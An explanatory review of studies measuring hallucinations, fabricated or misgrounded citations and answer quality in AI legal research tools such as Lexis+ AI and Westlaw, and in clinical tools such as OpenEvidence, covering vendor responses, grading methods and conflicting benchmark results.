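In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026), Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli of the University of Luxembourg measured how often RAG systems add claims that their documents do not support. They paired two search methods, BM25 (keyword) and E5 (semantic), with four language models, the newest of which was GPT-5. The eight resulting systems answered 149 questions in English about the GDPR and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code.

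Software split each answer into claims, small factual statements that can be checked separately. A claim counted as a hallucination if neither the reference answer nor any retrieved passage supported it. The table gives the percentage of claims that were unsupported and the percentage of answers with at least one. The last two columns cover a separate set of 142 questions written by a legal expert, which the researchers gave to six of the systems.

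| Search and model | GDPR, claims | GDPR, answers | Civil code, claims | Civil code, answers | Expert GDPR, answers | Expert civil code, answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 + Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 | 29.5 | 17.9 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 40.8 |
| BM25 + Mixtral-8x7B | 3.4 | 20.1 | 16.4 | 41.1 | – | – |
| BM25 + GPT-4 | 2.9 | 30.9 | 4.1 | 15.5 | 18.3 | 9.9 |
| BM25 + GPT-5 | 1.5 | 20.1 | 1.2 | 8.3 | 22.5 | 33.8 |
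| E5 + Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 48.3 | 11.2 | 32.1 | 25.4 | 33.8 |
| E5 + Mixtral-8x7B | 4.7 | 21.5 | 4.7 | 13.7 | – | – |
| E5 + GPT-4 | 3.0 | 20.1 | 3.3 | 9.5 | 4.2 | 8.5 |
| E5 + GPT-5 | 5.6 | 36.2 | 4.9 | 22.0 | 18.3 | 25.4 |

These rates leave out an important kind of legal error, in which a system faithfully copies a claim from the wrong passage. A system could therefore apply an inapplicable rule and still score well. A true statement, however, counts as a hallucination if it appears in neither the passages nor the reference answer.

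The rates in the table are rough because the checking software also made mistakes. In the benchmark paper, Das and colleagues compared its labels with a legal expert's. When the software labelled a claim as neither supported nor contradicted, the expert agreed only 68% of the time for GDPR claims and 53% of the time for civil-code claims. The software also caught only one of the seven GDPR claims that contradicted the text.

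The researchers say the expert's questions reproduced the main trends, but this holds better for the weak systems than for the strong ones. BM25 with GPT-5 had the lowest rates on the original civil-code questions, at 8.3% of answers, but reached 33.8% on the expert's questions, level with one of the Llama systems. E5 with GPT-4 did best on both expert sets. A firm that chose a system based on the original questions could easily have picked the wrong one.

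The systems did particularly poorly on questions with a false premise. When asked how the GDPR requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry, many systems answered as if the GDPR had such a requirement, which it does not. The original set had only 13 false-premise questions, too few to support strong conclusions. The expert wrote 26 about the GDPR alone, and all six systems did worse on these than on general research questions. For BM25 with GPT-5, 30.8% of answers to false-premise questions contained an unsupported claim, compared with 15.6% for general ones. The pattern was weaker on the civil code, where four of the six systems did worse on false-premise questions.

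### From claim errors to answer errors

A low error rate per claim can still spoil many answers. With BM25 and GPT-5, the average GDPR answer contained 17.9 claims, of which 1.5% were unsupported. If each claim had the same chance of being unsupported, independently of the rest, the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim would be:

1 − 0.985^17.9 ≈ 24%

The actual share was 20.1% (30 of 149 answers). The shortfall suggests that the unsupported claims cluster in fewer answers.

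The clustering is stronger than this comparison implies. The 1.5% is an average of the rates for each answer, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. Das and colleagues found 51 unsupported claims among roughly 2,670, or 1.9%. At that rate, independent errors would affect about 29% of answers, and about seven answers would contain two or more. Instead, 15 did, half of all the affected answers. The answers varied greatly in length and long ones collect more errors, but that probably explains only a small part of the clustering. A poor search is another likely cause, since it can affect every claim that the model bases on the results. A reader who finds one unsupported claim therefore has good reason to check the rest of the answer.

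By the same formula, longer answers are more likely to contain an unsupported claim. At 1.5% per claim, the chance is about 7% for an answer with five claims and about 45% for one with 40. On the GDPR questions, E5 with GPT-4 had twice the error rate per claim of BM25 with GPT-5, 3.0% against 1.5%. But its answers were shorter, averaging 6.9 claims against about 18, and the share of answers containing an unsupported claim was 20.1% for both. The longer answers covered more of what the reference answers contained, 78% against 63%, but gave the reader more claims to check.

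## Tests of commercial legal research assistants

The Luxembourg researchers built the eight systems they tested, but law firms mostly buy commercial products, which are harder for outsiders to test. LexisNexis's terms of service, for example, prohibit automated queries, so researchers have to paste in every question and read every answer themselves.

The best-known test is the Stanford audit by Magesh and colleagues, which included the Wilgarten question. They ran it between March and May 2024. The vendors have changed the products since, so its figures are now mainly a historical baseline.

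### The Stanford audit

The researchers wrote 202 questions and ran all but one only after registering the set publicly, so they could not pick questions that the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including practice questions for the bar exam and requests for well-known rules, such as the four factors of fair use. Another 70 had answers that depended on the place or date, for example because federal appeals courts disagree. Thirty asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The remaining 22 had a false premise. One of these asked for a case allowing a pedestrian to be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

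The audit covered Lexis+ AI and two products from Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research searches cases, statutes and regulations. Ask Practical Law AI searches only the company's own how-to guides, checklists and templates for lawyers. For comparison, the researchers asked GPT-4 the same questions without a document search, and told it to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary.

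Legally trained graders scored each answer by hand. An accurate answer was both correct and grounded, and a hallucinated one was incorrect or misgrounded. Graders counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that cited nothing for their key claims. To check the grading, another person scored 48 answers without seeing the first grades and agreed on 41. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. That is good for legal questions, but it means that gaps of a few percentage points between products are weak evidence of a real difference.

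The table uses the study's counts for each type of question. Its text gives a slightly lower figure, 62%, for Practical Law's incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of answers that were not incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
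| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4, no search | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

Lexis+ AI did best by a wide margin. Westlaw's tool gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4, which had no documents to draw on. Westlaw's tool hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but mainly because more of its answers were incomplete. Its answers were also longer, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which probably contributed to its errors.

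The products handled false premises better than the Luxembourg systems did. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on four of the 22 false-premise questions and GPT-4 on two. The grading helped, because a reply that no relevant source could be found counted as correct on these questions but not on the others. Some premises, like the stolen sunlight, were also so absurd that they were easy to recognize as false.

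### Why refusing most questions did not make the other answers reliable

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI both hallucinated on 17% of the questions, but Lexis+ AI gave 165 complete answers and Ask Practical Law AI gave only 74. A complete answer from Ask Practical Law AI was therefore more than twice as likely to contain a hallucination as one from Lexis+ AI.

Selective risk is the error rate among the questions a tool answers. The last column of the table is close to it, although it also leaves out correct answers without citations. If a tool declines the questions it would probably get wrong, its selective risk falls. Practical Law's refusals depended instead on what its collection contained. All 20 of its answers on how one Supreme Court decision had treated another and all ten on the year of a decision were incomplete, because how-to guides rarely contain this information.

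The tool tended to answer when the guides covered a related subject. It gave full answers to 15 of the 20 bar exam questions and hallucinated in nine of them. It gave full answers to eight of the 19 questions on disagreements between federal appeals courts and hallucinated in seven of them. One bar exam question asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a plane crash, which depends on negligence law, but the tool retrieved guidance on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases.

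In another example, the tool's answer was that people under domestic violence restraining orders could be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit. According to the guide it cited, the Fifth Circuit had struck down the federal ban on such people possessing guns. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling in June 2024, so the tool's answer became roughly right about two months after the test.

### Holdings turned upside down

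The Westlaw tool several times stated the opposite of what a court had decided. In *Chizmar v. Mackie*, a case about a misdiagnosis, an Alaska trial court ruled out damages for emotional harm without physical injury, and the state's supreme court reversed that ruling. The tool presented the trial court's view as the supreme court's. It made a similar error with *Doo v. Packwood*, a California case about a covenant that kept a grocery store out of a building. The trial court found the covenant unenforceable, but the appeals court disagreed.

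Appeal judges usually describe the ruling under review before they say whether it was right. A passage from that part of the judgment can closely match a user's question and still state a view that the court went on to reject.

The Westlaw tool also misstated a Supreme Court decision. *Robers v. United States* concerned a rule that reduces what a fraudster owes when the victim gets back "any part" of the lost property. The Court held that a bank's receipt of the collateral for a fraudulent loan does not count as getting back part of the property, but the tool's answer described *Robers* as establishing that it does.

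A lawyer could spot some other errors without opening the case. The tool also reported that the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court's decision in *Millbrook v. United States*, which no state court has the power to do. Lexis+ AI made comparable mistakes, though less often. It described *Arturo D.*, a California decision on searching a car for a driver's documents, as good law and cited *People v. Lopez* in support. *Lopez* had overturned *Arturo D.*

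### What the vendors replied

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. It compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI, and critics objected that these products do different jobs. In the study, Practical Law's tool accepted the false premise that Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that Greg Lambert of the law firm Jackson Walker put the same question to Westlaw's tool, which answered that she had not dissented.

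Daniel Ho, one of the Stanford researchers, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. In Thomson Reuters' *AI on Trial*, the product manager Emily Colbert replied that the researchers had used the wrong product, because the company had designed Ask Practical Law AI to decline questions outside its guides. Colbert also wrote that the company had provided access to the Westlaw tool in the days before publication, but Magesh and colleagues say it did so after the first release.

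Colbert reasonably objected to how the refusals were treated. A product that declines questions outside its collection is working as intended, and a low share of accurate answers is a poor reason to mark it down. But this does not excuse the 34 hallucinations among the questions it answered. When the researchers added the Westlaw tool, which Thomson Reuters had called the right one for the work, it hallucinated on twice as many questions as either of the other tools.

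Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, then wrote in a post on behalf of Thomson Reuters that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers had graded each answer to hundreds of real research questions, and a more senior lawyer had settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the Stanford figure was worse because the study included kinds of questions that customers rarely or never ask. The post did not include the company's questions or its definition of an accurate answer.

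The Stanford counts allow a partial check of this explanation. Questions about the author, year or formal citation of a case may well be rare on Westlaw, and the tool gave incomplete answers to 23 of the 30 in the test. Without these 30 questions, its share of accurate answers rises from 42% to 48%, but its hallucination rate also rises, from 33% to 35%. It also hallucinated on nine of the 20 requests for well-known legal rules, which are very ordinary research questions. Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none of those 20 and GPT-4 on one. An unusual mix of questions therefore explains little of the gap, although a more lenient definition of accuracy could explain more.

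LexisNexis objected on different grounds. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, said in a statement printed in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024) that the company's own data suggested a much lower rate of hallucination. He also explained that, in the company's promise of "hallucination-free linked legal citations", a link means that the user can open the source, and a citation without a link is one that the company could not validate. Read this way, the promise rules out fabricated citations among the linked ones but not misgrounded ones, so the link to *Lopez* would have satisfied it.

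While disputing the rate, LexisNexis also advertised the ranking. In June 2024 it announced in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that its product gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Thomson Reuters' Ask Practical Law AI.

### Surveys of state law

Lawyers often need to know how a rule varies across the 50 states, and both companies sell AI features that promise such surveys within minutes. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested these features on unemployment insurance law. Attorneys at the US Department of Labor spend more than six months each year comparing the states' laws on the subject, and the researchers turned the resulting tables into 1,647 yes-or-no questions with official answers. One question asks whether a given state may deduct food stamp debts from a person's unemployment benefits.

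They also tested STARA, a research system that some of them had helped build. It tracks a legal code's structure and adds definitions and cross-references to each provision before a language model judges whether the provision is relevant. In the table, precision is the share of a system's "yes" answers that were right, and recall is the share of the true "yes" answers that it found. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low.

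| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 50% | 50% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Best standard RAG system from earlier work | 66% | 57% | 81% | 0.67 |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% | 0.64 |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% | 0.41 |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% | 0.81 |
| STARA, after corrections to the answer key | 92% | 94% | 89% | 0.91 |

The two commercial tools had similar accuracy but failed in opposite ways. Westlaw's gave far too many "yes" answers, producing 596 apparent false positives. On the food stamp question, it wrongly listed 20 states as having the power to make deductions. It typically cited a real provision on a related subject, such as deducting child support or recovering overpaid unemployment benefits, as if it granted that power. A lawyer can catch these misgrounded citations by reading the provision.

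Lexis+ AI produced only 97 false positives but missed about 70% of the provisions it should have found. A miss is harder to catch than a false positive because the lawyer has no citation to check. Lexis+ AI's answers also depended on how many states the user selected. When the researchers asked 24 questions about excluded jobs for three states at a time instead of all 50, half of its answers changed and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. Westlaw's tool answered "yes" to all of these questions, so its answers were perfectly consistent.

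Westlaw's survey feature accepts only 300 characters per question, compared with 5,000 for Lexis+ AI. The researchers had to shorten the definitions and context for each question, and could not properly test some of the more complex questions. Fuller questions might have produced better answers, so the result does not isolate the quality of the underlying model, although customers face the same limit.

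#### Errors in the official answers

Afane and colleagues checked STARA's 181 apparent false positives against the statutes and found that 135 were genuine provisions that the Department of Labor had left out. Many concerned a state's grounds for waiving repayment of overpaid benefits. Correcting the answer key for these omissions raised STARA's measured accuracy to 92%.

The researchers did not run the same full check on the commercial tools because reviewing almost 600 false positives from Westlaw would have taken too long. The commercial tools therefore have no figure comparable to the 92%, and the fair comparison is 83% against 58% and 64%.

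A smaller check covered three types of question on which STARA had found seven provisions that the department had missed. Westlaw's tool had found five of the seven and Lexis+ AI three. If those proportions held for all 135, correcting the key would raise Westlaw's accuracy by three or four percentage points and lower that of Lexis+ AI by about one, because some of its "no" answers that matched the faulty key would now be wrong. This estimate rests on only seven provisions, but it suggests that STARA's lead would be about 30 points on the corrected key, wider than on the original one.

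STARA had other advantages. Its developers wrote search filters for each batch of questions, and the full run took days of computing, while the commercial features answer in minutes. The comparison shows that a slower system built around the structure of statutes can do much better on this task, but not that a vendor could offer the same quality at the speed and price of the commercial features.

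### The Vals AI comparison with lawyers

Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, reported more favourable results. Its first legal report, in February 2025, covered tasks such as summarising documents but left out legal research. Its second, the *VLAIR* study of October 2025, put 200 research questions from US law firms to three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, and to ChatGPT with web search. Lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions within two weeks and could use any tools except generative AI. Vals AI later dropped one question because it named the wrong jurisdiction.

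Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy made up 50% of the score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and clarity and presentation 10%. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. The legal AI products averaged 80% on accuracy, the same as ChatGPT, but scored six points higher on sources. This supports the idea that a curated legal database improves the sources an answer cites more than its accuracy.

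These percentages are not comparable with the Stanford ones. The Vals AI graders gave each answer up to three points for accuracy, and an answer with factual errors could still earn two if the errors were minor and its conclusion was right. A product that earned two points this way on every answer would score 67%, but the Stanford rules would count all of its answers as hallucinations.

The scoring also favoured long answers. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations, the lawyers gave a short reply with one weak case and scored 18%, while the AI products set out the exceptions at length and scored 80% to 100%. But the lawyers had fewer scores of zero, and they did better on questions that relied on professional context. One question concerned a "sponsor" selling through an unlicensed "broker". A securities lawyer recognises this as a question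 about selling securities, but some of the AI products took it to be about real estate. The lawyers scored 100% on it and the AI products between 3% and 80%.

The tools did poorly on surveys across states in this test too. The 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction scored 14 points lower on average than the rest. On the only 50-state survey, Counsel Stack timed out and Alexi summarised a secondary source instead of looking up each state's law.

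Alexi gave two replies stating that it could not find the right documents, and Midpage and ChatGPT gave eight each. Some of these replies earned partial credit, especially those stating that ChatGPT had not found a particular judgment but then answering from memory. The scores are therefore a poor measure of whether a product declines to answer when it lacks evidence.

Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters appears in the results. Vals AI tested only products whose makers agreed, and let them withdraw before publication. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part and then chose not to have its results published. If vendors with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published scores will be better than those of the market as a whole. Vals AI also disclosed that at least one participant was its customer.

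Vals AI's newer *Immigration Bench*, updated in October 2026, tests language models instead of research products. The best general model scored 75.44% on its 262 expert-written questions about US immigration law. A research tool built on such a model could do better or worse, depending on what its search retrieves.

### Errors that reached the courts

Afane and colleagues note that courts worldwide have dealt with more than 400 cases of authority fabricated by AI, and that most of the reported incidents involved consumer chatbots. This fits the expectation that retrieval reduces invented cases, but it is weaker evidence of each product's relative risk, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with each one. Judges can also notice a fabricated case much more easily than a reversed holding, so court records probably undercount the errors that legal research tools are most likely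 to make.

Some of the orders do involve tools made for lawyers. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case from 2025, a lawyer prepared an outline with CoCounsel and Westlaw Precision, both from Thomson Reuters, and with Google's general chatbot Gemini. A second law firm used the outline to write a brief without checking the citations. About nine of the brief's 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. The order did not establish which of the tools produced the false citations.

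The link is clearer in *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a federal case in Wyoming the same year. A lawyer at Morgan & Morgan asked the firm's own AI platform to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases cited in the filing did not exist. This shows that a tool intended for lawyers can invent cases, but the platform was an in-house system, so it doesn't show how often commercial research products do.

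### Applying the results to current products

The Stanford rates were out of date almost immediately. The researchers noticed Lexis+ AI's answers changing during testing, and LexisNexis released a new version in late April 2024, around the time they finished testing the old one. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises lawyers to read the study with caution for this reason. Even in 2024, the rates did not show how often a typical customer would encounter hallucinations, because Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions to test whether retrieval had solved the problem.

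Newer language models have probably reduced some of the errors, particularly plain misreadings of a passage. It is hard to say by how much, because neither of the later studies tested the ordinary research assistants that LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters sell. The state-law study covered only the two vendors' survey features, and the Vals AI study covered other companies' products. The evidence therefore doesn't support quoting the audit's 17% or 33% as a current error rate, or concluding from the audit's age that the errors have gone.

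The most direct test of the current products would be to repeat the audit. The Stanford team published a random half of its questions and answers and withheld the rest so that developers could not tune their products to the whole set. Someone with access to the current products and both halves could run all the questions. A much better score on the published half than on the withheld half would suggest that a vendor had fixed the known questions without fixing the underlying fault.

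## Tests of clinical literature-search tools

The graders in the Stanford legal audit checked both the accuracy of each answer and its citations, but medical researchers have usually tested only one of these. Most audits of clinical tools check only whether the references exist, while the largest comparisons ask doctors which answer they prefer. Far fewer studies check claims against their cited sources.

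Many of these tests include OpenEvidence, a tool for clinicians that searches the medical literature and writes answers with references. American doctors send it more than a million questions a day, according to *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether the references exist

In *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026), five medical students each asked ChatGPT-5 the same 70 questions, drawn from American orthopaedic guidelines, and requested references. The 350 answers contained 2,736 references. The students classed 7.13% as fabricated and found no error in 49.34%. The other 43.5% existed but had at least one mistake, often in the title or the PMID, the article's ID number in the PubMed index of biomedical papers. Some PMIDs were wrong by a single digit. Only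 28 of the 350 answers had an error-free reference list.

The 7.13% could be too high or too low. The students counted a real study as fabricated if PubMed did not list it, which inflates the figure. But ChatGPT sometimes merged the titles of two similar studies, and the students may have recorded some of these fabricated references as title errors. ChatGPT could also search the web during the test, and nobody recorded when it did, so the figure may mix references it looked up with references it generated from memory.

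Results were worse in another orthopaedic test, which had search switched on throughout. For *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.3 in March 2026 how to treat open fractures, then asked for three references for each of the 15 steps in its answer. They could not verify 15 of the 45 references as PubMed articles, although that count can include real books and guidelines. Only 11 references were free of errors, and eight of those were the same review article repeated under different steps. The test was a single conversation, so its results are a poor guide to the model's average performance. Asking for sources only after ChatGPT had written its answer may also have made the references worse.

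The number of references requested seems to matter too. Di Febo, Jeanneret Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools*, tested ChatGPT-5 and three literature-search tools (Elicit, Consensus and Scite), all with live search. The four topics concerned cardiac resynchronisation therapy, a pacemaker treatment for heart failure. When the researchers took up to ten references per question, all 565 references from the AI tools existed. They then asked ChatGPT-5 for longer lists of clinical studies, and ten of the 59 references it gave were fabricated. All ten came after the eleventh reference in a list, and nine were in a list of 22 on a newer topic.

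Di Febo and colleagues matched the length of each list to a published systematic review, and the review on the newer topic had found 22 suitable studies. The literature was therefore large enough to fill the list, which is evidence against their suggestion that fabrication starts when a user asks for more references than the literature can supply. ChatGPT-5 more likely ran out of search results and made up the rest of the list.

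*Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias* (Kang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with four general chatbots. In April 2025 the researchers asked the free version of each tool ten questions from parents about surgery for hypospadias, a birth defect of the penis. The article's main text does not specify whether the chatbots searched the web. OpenEvidence gave 47 references, all real.

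Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a much larger audit, *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*. They gave OpenEvidence 150 standard prompts and checked all 4,979 citations in its answers. They confirmed none as fabricated, though three abstracts had attribution errors.

| Test | System | Search | References | Fabricated or not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
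| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5 | Available, use not recorded | 2,736 | 7% |
| Kutluay and Kondil | ChatGPT-5.3 | On | 45 | 33% |
| Di Febo and colleagues, up to ten references | ChatGPT-5 | On | 154 | 0% |
| Di Febo and colleagues, longer lists | ChatGPT-5 | On | 59 | 17% |
| Di Febo and colleagues, up to ten references | Elicit, Consensus and Scite | On | 411 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues | DeepSeek | Not specified | 39 | 33% |
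| Kang and colleagues | Zhipu Qingyan | Not specified | 17 | 24% |
| Kang and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o | Not specified | 33 | 15% |
| Kang and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not specified | 40 | 0% |
| Kang and colleagues | OpenEvidence | Built in | 47 | 0% |
| Lotan and colleagues | OpenEvidence | Built in | 4,979 | None confirmed |

The last column is only roughly comparable across studies. For example, Di Febo and colleagues corrected small errors and counted a reference as fabricated only if they could not trace it to any source. Still, results for ChatGPT with search switched on range from 0% to 33%, so a chatbot's ability to search gives a doctor little assurance that its references exist.

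None of Gemini's 40 references was counted as fabricated, but 34 were general mentions of guidelines without enough detail to look them up. The references from OpenEvidence, Elicit and Consensus were both real and specific.

*Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of ChatGPT's distinct references did not exist, while OpenEvidence had no fabricated references. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the librarians who ran the test collected their data in August and September 2024, mostly with free versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced.

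### Whether the references support the claims

Lotan and colleagues state that they did not test whether the references support OpenEvidence's clinical claims, so their audit does not measure misgrounded citations. The answers they audited had about 33 citations each. Baethge and Jergas found that about 8% of references in medical papers written by people seriously misreported their source. If OpenEvidence had the same error rate, an average answer would contain two or three such references, and an audit that checks only whether references exist would not detect them.

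SourceCheckup, an automated checker that Kevin Wu and colleagues described in *Nature Communications* in 2025, tests whether an answer's cited sources support what it says. It splits the answer into separate statements and compares each one with the text of its cited sources. The researchers ran it on seven language models' answers to 800 medical questions, which gave about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their own sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the answers contained at least one. These rates are for general models that are now old, and an unsupported statement can still be true.

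The 2026 audits mostly checked whether a reference fits the topic, which is easier than checking whether it supports the answer. Kutluay and Kondil found that all 30 of the references they could verify suited the step they were listed under. In the cardiology study, three heart specialists rated each article's relevance to the question without knowing which tool had found it. They typically rated 90% of ChatGPT-5's results as relevant and 20% of Scite's, with Elicit and Consensus in between. But a paper on antibiotics for open fractures can suit the heading "early antibiotics" and still contradict the timing or the drug that the answer recommends.

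In one answer about the success rate of hypospadias surgery, OpenEvidence gave a reoperation rate of 51.8% but left out that the figure came from complex repeat operations. This would have badly misinformed a parent whose son was about to have a first, simple repair. UW School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) reports similar errors in OpenEvidence's answers about medicines, including misread research and a dangerously high dose.

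These cases show that OpenEvidence can misuse real sources, but not how often it does. A doctor would need to know that to decide how many of the 33 citations to open.

### Real references and unsafe answers

Kang and colleagues also had eight reviewers grade the safety of all 50 answers about hypospadias, without knowing which system had written them. The reviewers gave nine ratings of "severe". Five were for three of the ten answers from OpenEvidence, the only system whose references were all verifiable. DeepSeek, which had fabricated a third of its references, received none.

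In one of the three, OpenEvidence recommended routine hormone treatment before surgery for the milder form of the condition, although European guidelines reserve it for certain more serious cases. In another, a parent asked what to do if a child had trouble urinating after the operation. This can mean a blocked catheter, which may need emergency care, but the tool replied with an academic list of possible causes. In the third, it understated how long full recovery takes.

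Judging OpenEvidence on this test alone would be unfair. Its makers designed it for clinicians, and a surgeon would probably read the list of causes differently from a parent. The test covered ten questions in one narrow field and used a version from April 2025. A system that gives specific advice also gives reviewers more to object to than a vague one. But a tool can clearly cite accurately and still give unsafe advice, so a clean reference audit is no evidence that the advice is safe.

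Other small tests have had better results. In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries tried OpenEvidence on ten common conditions and rated about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate. The figure is hard to rely on because the clinicians were also the study's authors. They also found that OpenEvidence's answers matched local guidelines better for searches from the United States than for those from other countries.

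### Two large comparisons with opposite winners

In June 2026 two groups finished much larger comparisons of OpenEvidence with general models, and they reached opposite conclusions.

The first study came from researchers at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. Their preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, the AI assistant of a reference work that many hospitals use. It used two public question sets. MedQA contains multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, and HealthBench, which OpenAI built, contains health conversations with a scoring guide for each reply. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models and a third test, added at the reviewers' urging, in which doctors graded answers to clinicians'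 real questions.

Feng and colleagues ran the second comparison, on a question set they named Real-POCQi, short for real-world point-of-care queries. It remains a preprint.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Real-POCQi |
|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 100, from clinicians using NYU Langone's in-house GPT | 620, from doctors using OpenEvidence in one week of June 2026 |
| Public question sets | MedQA and HealthBench | HealthBench (187 questions) |
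| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Clinical tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Doctors who graded | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states, matched to the question's specialty |
| Grading | Each answer alone, from 1 to 4 | Two answers side by side |
| Access to OpenEvidence | Website | Programming interface (API) |
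| Who released the data | Scoring guide and sample questions only | All questions, answers and ratings |
| Doctors rated highest | Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenEvidence |

On the 100 NYU questions, the doctors gave Gemini an average of 3.62 out of 4, GPT 3.54 and Claude 3.52. The free AI summaries in Google's search results scored 3.27, slightly above OpenEvidence at 3.24 and UpToDate at 3.17. All twelve doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools.

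OpenEvidence trailed partly because of its low score for clarity, which averaged 2.84. The doctors also scored correctness, completeness and safety. If the overall score is a simple average of the four, OpenEvidence averaged about 3.37 on those three, which is closer to the leaders. No system produced significantly more harmful or false content than the others.

Feng and colleagues report a "win difference", the share of comparisons that a system won minus the share it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. The general models could search the web, so OpenEvidence was not the only system with access to sources.

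Most of that lead came from mild preferences. If we count only the pairs in which a doctor rated one answer "much better", OpenEvidence's accuracy figure falls to +9.6, against +2.8 for Claude and +0.2 for Gemini. Length also matters, though mostly for GPT-5.5, whose answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons. Its accuracy deficit disappeared when its answer was longer. OpenEvidence stayed ahead even when its answer was shorter.

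### Why the results may differ

Each study took its real questions from users of the kind of product that won in that study. Doctors may well send different questions to different tools, so both results could be right for their own questions. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical education centre, told Simon Spichak, for *Generalist Versus Specialist* (2026), that OpenEvidence is good for a simple lookup such as a drug dose, but that tricky cases go to a general model. Many Real-POCQi questions are such lookups, for example what size separates a lung nodule from a lung mass.

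Differences in the questions cannot fully explain the studies' conflicting results, because both studies also used HealthBench. AI models graded that part of the *Nature Medicine* study, and the general models did better. When Feng and colleagues had doctors compare answers to HealthBench questions, OpenEvidence did better, although its lead on accuracy shrank to 14 points. This suggests that the choice of graders may explain part of the difference, but the studies also used different model versions and scoring methods, so the comparison cannot isolate the graders' effect.

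The *Nature Medicine* study had an obvious conflict of interest in its grading because it used AI graders from companies whose models it was testing. An early version used only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score answers on OpenAI's benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5 was one of the models tested. A reviewer called this circular in the *Peer Review File* published with the article. The researchers then switched to a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were the three general models being tested.

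Later evidence supports the reviewer's worry. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer the 620 Real-POCQi questions and then rank all the answers with authorship hidden. Every model favoured its own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher, out of eight, than the other judges did. A majority vote reduces this problem, since two of the three judges are rating an answer that isn't their own. It doesn't remove any preference that general models share for each other's style, and neither clinical tool had a judge on the panel.

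Even so, biased AI judges are probably not the main reason for the disagreement. Feng and colleagues had three general models repeat the doctors' comparisons. The models also tended to rank OpenEvidence first, and differed from the doctors mainly on the order of the rest. In the *Nature Medicine* study, the human graders also preferred the general models. The disagreement between the two groups of doctors remains unexplained. Feng and colleagues cite their larger, specialty-matched panel and their side-by-side format, which they consider more accurate than scoring answers one at a time.

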